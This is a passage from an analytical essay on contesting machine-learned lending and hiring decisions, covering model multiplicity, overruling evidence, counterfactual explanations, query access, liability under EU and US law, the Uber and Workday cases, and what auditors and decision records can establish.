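The bound can never exceed 50%, so it cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It also applies to a network drawn at random from the training procedure, whereas the applicant faces one particular network. If 70 of 100 equally good networks refuse someone, the refusal may well be correct.

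The lender could equally use multiplicity against people it approved. If 30 of the 100 networks would refuse a successful applicant, the lender could cite the same 30% as a reason to withdraw the loan. Promising to use disagreement only in applicants' favour would prevent this, but that promise would be a lending policy and does not follow from the theorem.

Equal accuracy can also be easy to achieve. The lender has no repayment records for people it has always refused, so a model that approves everyone like 001 can score just as well on the records as one that refuses them all. This shows how little evidence the lender has for the refusal, but any group that the lender always refuses could make the same argument. Freiesleben and colleagues limit the problem by counting only models that come from the lender's own procedure. They also ask the lender to sample the models at random, without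 looking at the applicant's data. Even with these safeguards, multiplicity is a better reason to review a decision than to overturn it.

### A fact that the model leaves out

Suppose that 70% of people like applicant 001 would repay, so that refusing the loan is correct given the three recorded facts. The applicant also has a guarantor, and the lender gets its money back on 90% of such loans with a guarantor. Once the guarantor is considered, the refusal is no longer correct. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence and base the idea on the principle of total evidence, which requires beliefs to take account of everything known.

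They support it with a theorem that, on average, the best possible predictor makes no more normatively wrong decisions with additional facts than without them. The proof treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so it guarantees the result only for a threshold of one half.

If 100 people each have an 85% chance of repaying, a lender with a threshold of 80% approves them all and can expect 15 defaults. A new fact then divides them into 50 people with a 95% chance and 50 with a 75% chance. The lender approves the first 50, of whom 2.5 default on average, and refuses the other 50, of whom 37.5 on average would have repaid. The expected number of wrong decisions has risen from 15 to 40.

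The principle still holds if we weight each error by its cost to the lender. If a repaid loan earns 10 and a default costs 40, the expected profit rises from 250 to 375. But 50 people lose a loan they would otherwise have had. Inviting applicants to name a guarantor could therefore hurt those who have none, if the lender starts to treat the lack of one as a bad sign.

The lending network has no input for guarantors, so it cannot produce the 90% figure. The applicant has to argue for that figure, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. Overruling evidence can justify a reversal only if the lender employs someone with the authority to weigh it.

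In their view, the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view would cover additional facts, and the preamble's language on correcting inaccurate data and minimising errors would cover the rest. This reading stretches the text most on multiplicity, which the regulation never mentions.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Freiesleben and colleagues consider only whether a decision fits the lender's aims and the evidence. Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, where a counterfactual can be strong evidence. If a lender is not allowed to use a certain fact, showing that the decision would have been different had only that fact been different reveals a violation, however likely the applicant is to repay.

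Suppose a law prohibits lenders from using addresses. If applicant 001 would have got the loan in another postcode, the lender broke that law. But this doesn't prove that 001 should get the loan. Of the four rules that ignore postcodes and most closely match the network, two approve 001 and two refuse. The lender would have to choose a lawful rule and decide again.

A counterfactual is often only part of the evidence needed to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. A counterfactual could show that better test results would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his disorder affected the results and that it was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point.

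The relevant counterfactual may also be one that nobody generates. Search programs look for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, so they may report one more year of experience and omit that a change of race would also have reversed it. Two traits may matter only together, so that a Black woman would have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. With ten suspect yes-or-no traits, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test. An employer who chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones, a practice that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

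A model can also apply a sound pattern to someone it doesn't fit. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron in the body. A counterfactual about his diet would reveal the pattern, and his diagnosis would then be evidence for overruling the prediction. However, he would need to know enough medicine to connect his diagnosis to the pattern.

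### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Applicant 001 could ask what the network would have decided with a different address, even if the lender's letter mentioned only income. Because the applicant chooses the questions, the lender has less opportunity to hide an awkward answer.

Many people won't know what to ask. Behm knew about his disorder but may not have realised it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, and acknowledge that this makes the proposal expensive.

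Every answer also reveals something about the model, and simple models are the easiest to copy. Thirteen well-chosen queries that return exact probabilities fully reveal a logistic regression with twelve inputs, whereas a yes or no reveals at most one bit. Freiesleben and colleagues define query access as access to the model's estimates, but an applicant who wants to know whether a correction would reverse the decision needs only a yes or no. A limit on queries per person does not stop people from pooling their answers, since 1,000 applicants with ten queries each could collect 10,000 answers.

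Huang and Grote also warn that people who understand a model can manipulate what it measures, and that privileged people find this easier. The risk depends on the fact being measured. Knowing that a past default counts does little to help an applicant cheat if the lender's records are sound, but using a friend's address in an unflagged postcode is easy. A steady job is harder to fake and makes repayment more likely. The risk of manipulation is therefore a better reason to check inputs and drop weak proxies than to refuse all queries. The risk of someone copying the model is a stronger reason to limit queries, particularly if the model is simple.

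### What people do with explanations

Public debate has focused more on procedures than on evidence. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. Most envisioned the same process as for human decisions, such as an internal review or an appeal to an ombudsman or court. Many said an explanation was necessary, but few said what it should contain, and none described in detail how a person would request a review. Some warned against leaving the whole burden of contesting decisions to the people harmed, who can rarely detect discrimination from their own case. The submissions came mostly from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what refused applicants want.

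Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation. Many had difficulties appealing, such as missing instructions or no reply.

Explanations may also discourage people from appealing. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, reports an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable court ruling made with the help of AI. On a seven-point scale, explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 with an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation.

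Explanations make people more willing to accept a ruling, perhaps because they feel respected, which was the strongest link between explanations and trust. This helps when the ruling is right, but it also makes people less likely to challenge a wrong one. A general account of how the AI works had most of the effect, even though it gives people little basis for judging their own case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and half of all refused applicants appeal. If explanations reduce appeals by a fifth regardless of merit, reviewers have 100 fewer cases, but ten more wrong refusals go unchallenged. The other 90 appeals would have been against correct refusals, and a useful explanation would mainly deter those.

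Research suggests that explanations don't reliably help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who read text explanations gave up their own answer for a wrong AI suggestion 73.3% of the time if they had no AI experience, and 36.9% of the time if they did. A study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), found that one type of explanation increased trust in one of two experiments, but no type made trust more appropriate. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) traced about 94% of a rise in trust to people's sense that they understood the system, which may not match how well they actually understood it.

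These participants were judging advice, and the people in the Dublin experiment had only imagined losing a case. Someone who has lost a home or a loan may react differently. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of the effects on people whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system.

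## Deciding who answers for a learned rule

If applicant 001 shows that the refusal was wrong, someone has to reverse it, correct the model and perhaps pay compensation. If the refusal followed a written lending policy, the applicant could go to the people who approved the policy. But nobody wrote the two-of-three rule, and the lender that must defend it may have bought the network from another company without seeing the weights.

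Piernot observed in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has the legal duty. But that organisation often lacks the evidence to explain the decision. Business software commonly logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings and thresholds behind the result.

### One refusal, four parties

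Suppose a data company flags postcodes with many defaults and a software firm trains the lending network. The lender runs the network with a cut-off of 0, and an employee looks at each refusal before the letter goes out.

| Party | What it could know | What it owes under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Data company | How it flagged postcodes, and how old the flags are | Under the GDPR, accurate personal data, and notice of corrections to those who received the data |
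| Software firm | The inputs, the training data, the weights and the test results | Under the AI Act, sound training data, testing, documentation, automatic logs and instructions for users |
| Lender | The cut-off, the complaints, who repaid, and how often staff overrule the network | Under the GDPR, a lawful decision that the applicant can have explained and can contest. Under the AI Act, competent reviewers, monitoring and stored logs |
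| Reviewer | The applicant's file, and whatever the lender shows them about the score | Usually nothing separately, as an employee. The lender must give them training, authority and support |

The GDPR duties apply now, while the AI Act's duties for credit scoring start in December 2027. Under the AI Act, a lender that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the developer's duties, so editing the postcode out of h2 could make the lender responsible for documenting and testing the whole network. The SCHUFA ruling established that a company that supplies only a score can also fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

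The lender and the software firm can each blame the other without lying. If the lender lowered the cut-off from 0 to −2, applicant 001, with a score of −1.5, would get the loan, so the firm can say that the lender's cut-off caused the refusal. The lender can answer that the firm trained the network to subtract two points for the applicant's postcode.

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, an applicant who suffers damage from unlawful processing of their data can claim the full amount from any company that shares responsibility, without first resolving this argument. That company can then recover the others' shares from them. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refused loan. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

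### Whether anyone is to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On his account, we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control and foresee it. A programmer who writes a rule line by line meets this condition, but someone who trains a network receives a rule that they did not choose and may be unable to read.

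The argument is most convincing when everyone has been careful. In experiments by Marty and colleagues, networks given more training data stopped using a digit's shape and relied on memorised watermarks instead. In work by Dubiński and colleagues, a student model learned a rule about women's names from lists of numbers. If equally accurate networks disagree about applicant 001, the refusal may depend on random starting weights, which nobody picked for a reason. Dividing the work makes the result even harder to predict, since each party may know too little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands.

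Nobody wrote the rule, but people made the choices that led to it. Someone included the postcode in the data, someone chose missed payments as the thing to predict, and someone set the cut-off. Someone also put the network into use without comparing applicants such as 110 and 111, who differ only in postcode. They can be responsible without having foreseen the exact rule, just as a restaurant that leaves fish out of the fridge is responsible even if it can't predict which guest will fall ill. The risk that a network will use postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity is just as well known, and each published failure makes it harder for the next developer to call a similar one unforeseeable.

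Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* supports part of each side. Katyal describes models as the product of fallible creators who may miss bias in the data, but calls such omissions innocent. If they are innocent, there may be nobody to blame, even though people made every choice that led to the harm.

But blame is only one part of responsibility. Employers pay for many staff mistakes that they neither ordered nor foresaw, and a lender may have to explain and reverse its decision even if it wasn't careless. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) similarly separates culpability from accountability.

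People who argue that the gap exists can answer that a legal duty to pay does not show that anyone deserves blame, and that the duty may fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A reviewer who sees only "score −1.5, refuse" is in that position. The risk of burdening the wrong person is a good reason to place the duties on the companies that can test, change or withdraw the network, rather than to excuse them. For an ordinary lending model, the gap in blame is narrow, because the main risks are known and testable. Lawmakers can prevent a gap in the duties to explain and repair by assigning those duties to someone.

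### The Uber fine

Regulators already hold companies responsible for the automatic rules they use. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for making decisions about drivers without human involvement. The European Data Protection Board summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the account permanently. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

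According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the decision, the software looked for suspicious behavior such as taking needless detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them.

CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the authority found no human intervention in the decision process. Because there was no review to assess, the case does not settle how thorough a review must be.

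Uber disputes this. According to Sterling, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies provide for human review. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. PPC Land calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover. The legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

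Uber let a flag close an account before anyone had looked at it. That choice was enough for the authority's finding, whether Uber's software had learned its criteria or a programmer had written them. This fits the reply to Matthias, at least for the duty to involve a person.

A reviewer who approves everything does not solve the problem. European regulators' 2017 guidelines require meaningful involvement and reject a "token" review, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance adds that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must do so when a case warrants it. An employee who reviews 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. A low rate of overruling proves little by itself, because the network may be right. A lender could learn more by slipping in 20 test files with a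 wrong postcode and counting how many the reviewer catches.

### Suing the vendor

Someone harmed by a purchased model may prefer to sue the company that built it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. Every application failed, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

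US employment discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) discusses how this applies in *Mobley v. Workday*. In July 2024, the federal court in San Francisco allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent of employers because its software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but not those based on discriminatory effects. This matters for learned rules because a claim based on effects does not require anyone to have intended the rule.

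The judge contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program, who only supplies a tool even when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over forty. Chang would draw the line by who decides in practice, so a recommendation that recruiters almost never override would count as the vendor's decision. A company that merely publishes a model's weights would not become the agent of an employer who downloads them.

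One difficulty is that an agent normally works under the control of the party that hired it, yet employers cannot inspect Workday's proprietary rules. Chang replies that employers still have the right of control, because they can audit the results, overrule individual rejections, switch features off or end the contract. The argument is reasonable, but it also weakens any employer's claim that it could do nothing.

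Workday also objected to letting applicants over forty pursue the age claim together. It argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer, for example if a tool trains on that employer's own workforce. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court did not accept this as a reason to keep the claims separate and gave the collective action preliminary approval in May 2025. When a tool does learn this way, the employer's past hiring supplies the pattern and the vendor's training turns it into a rule, so it would be sensible to hold both responsible.

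In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of the claims in an amended complaint. The remaining claims include one about "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. A tool that looks only at qualifications could still use a proxy, because a gap in a work history can be a sign of illness. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment, where a judge can decide claims without a trial, within the next few years.

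### What an auditor can establish

A lawsuit like this one eventually needs evidence about the rule itself, and the evidence an auditor can provide depends on their access to the network. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit.

| Access | What the auditor needs | What it can establish | What stays open |
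|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The version that decides real cases, the cut-off, realistic applicants, and their group membership for comparisons between groups | That changing a postcode reverses particular decisions, and how often this happens in a sample | Whether the postcode matters in untested cases, and how the network uses it |
| Weights as well | The model file, the program that prepares the inputs, and permission to change units | Which units carry the effect, and in small networks a proof for every input | Why the network learned the rule |
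| Training data as well | The records, the definition of the outcome, and the training program | Which pattern the rule came from, and whether retraining without an input removes it | How staff used the scores, which only the lender's logs show |

An auditor who can query the lending network could compare four pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode, and would find that the decision changes in two pairs. With access to the weights, the auditor could show that postcode affects the decision only through h2. From the training data, the auditor might then learn whether people in flagged postcodes defaulted for another reason, such as outgoings above their income.

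An auditor can use queries to prove that a rule exists much more easily than to prove that it does not. Suppose the postcode changes the decision for one applicant in 1,000. An auditor who tests 1,000 randomly chosen applicants has a 37% chance of missing every such case (0.999^1,000). Testing about 3,000 applicants reduces this chance to 5%.

Companies may refuse the deeper levels of access. Katyal notes that proprietary algorithms are hard to scrutinize and proposes remedies that include whistleblower protection, since employees can see what outsiders cannot.

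### An audit that traced a rule to its target

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues published one of the best-known audits, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They examined a commercial score that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. They had the scores, medical records and bills of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and they knew what the score predicted. They compared how ill Black and White patients were when they had the same score.

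At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This disparity arose because the score predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

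Race was not an input, so an auditor who changed only a patient's race would have found no effect. The audit succeeded because the researchers could compare scores with a separate measure of health. The case also strongly supports the reply to Matthias, since somebody had chosen to predict costs. When the developer and the researchers tried a target that combined costs with health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84% in a national dataset.

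The published audit does not identify the product as a neural network, but the comparison would work on one because it doesn't require knowing how the score is produced. In a 2023 audit, Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* analysed a system that Rotterdam had used to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. That system used hundreds of decision trees rather than a neural network, and took 315 inputs. The reporters had the model, so they could change one input at a time. They found that being a woman or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's risk score.

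### Records for reconstructing a decision

An audit of the current network may not help someone an earlier version refused. Suppose applicant 001 complains a year later, and the lender's log contains only "−1.5, refused". Applicants 010 and 111 have the same score, so the lender cannot tell from the log which facts the network received. If the lender has since replaced the postcode with 0 inside h2, rerunning the application produces an approval, so the lender cannot reproduce the refusal.

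| Record | What it lets the lender show |
|---|---|
| The model version, with a stored copy of the weights | Which network produced the score |
| The inputs exactly as the network received them, and where each came from | Whether a fact was wrong, and who supplied it |
| The score, the cut-off and any later processing | Whether the score or the lender's own settings led to the refusal |
| Any extracted rule in use at the time, with its fidelity for each group and its other test results | Whether the reasons in the letter were true of that version |
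| The reviewer's decision and reasons, and what the reviewer saw | Whether a person really considered the case |

If the decision involved a language model, the lender also needs the prompt and any documents the system retrieved for it. A vendor that hosts the model may update or replace it, as Piernot warns, so the contract should oblige the vendor to keep old versions available. The lender can test its records by rerunning a few past decisions each month. If a score differs, either something is missing from the file or the model's output varies between runs, which the lender also needs to record.

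How long to keep these files depends on the law and on how late a complaint can arrive. The AI Act will require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which would be too short for the applicant who complains after a year. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a European lender has to set a period that covers likely complaints and be able to justify it.
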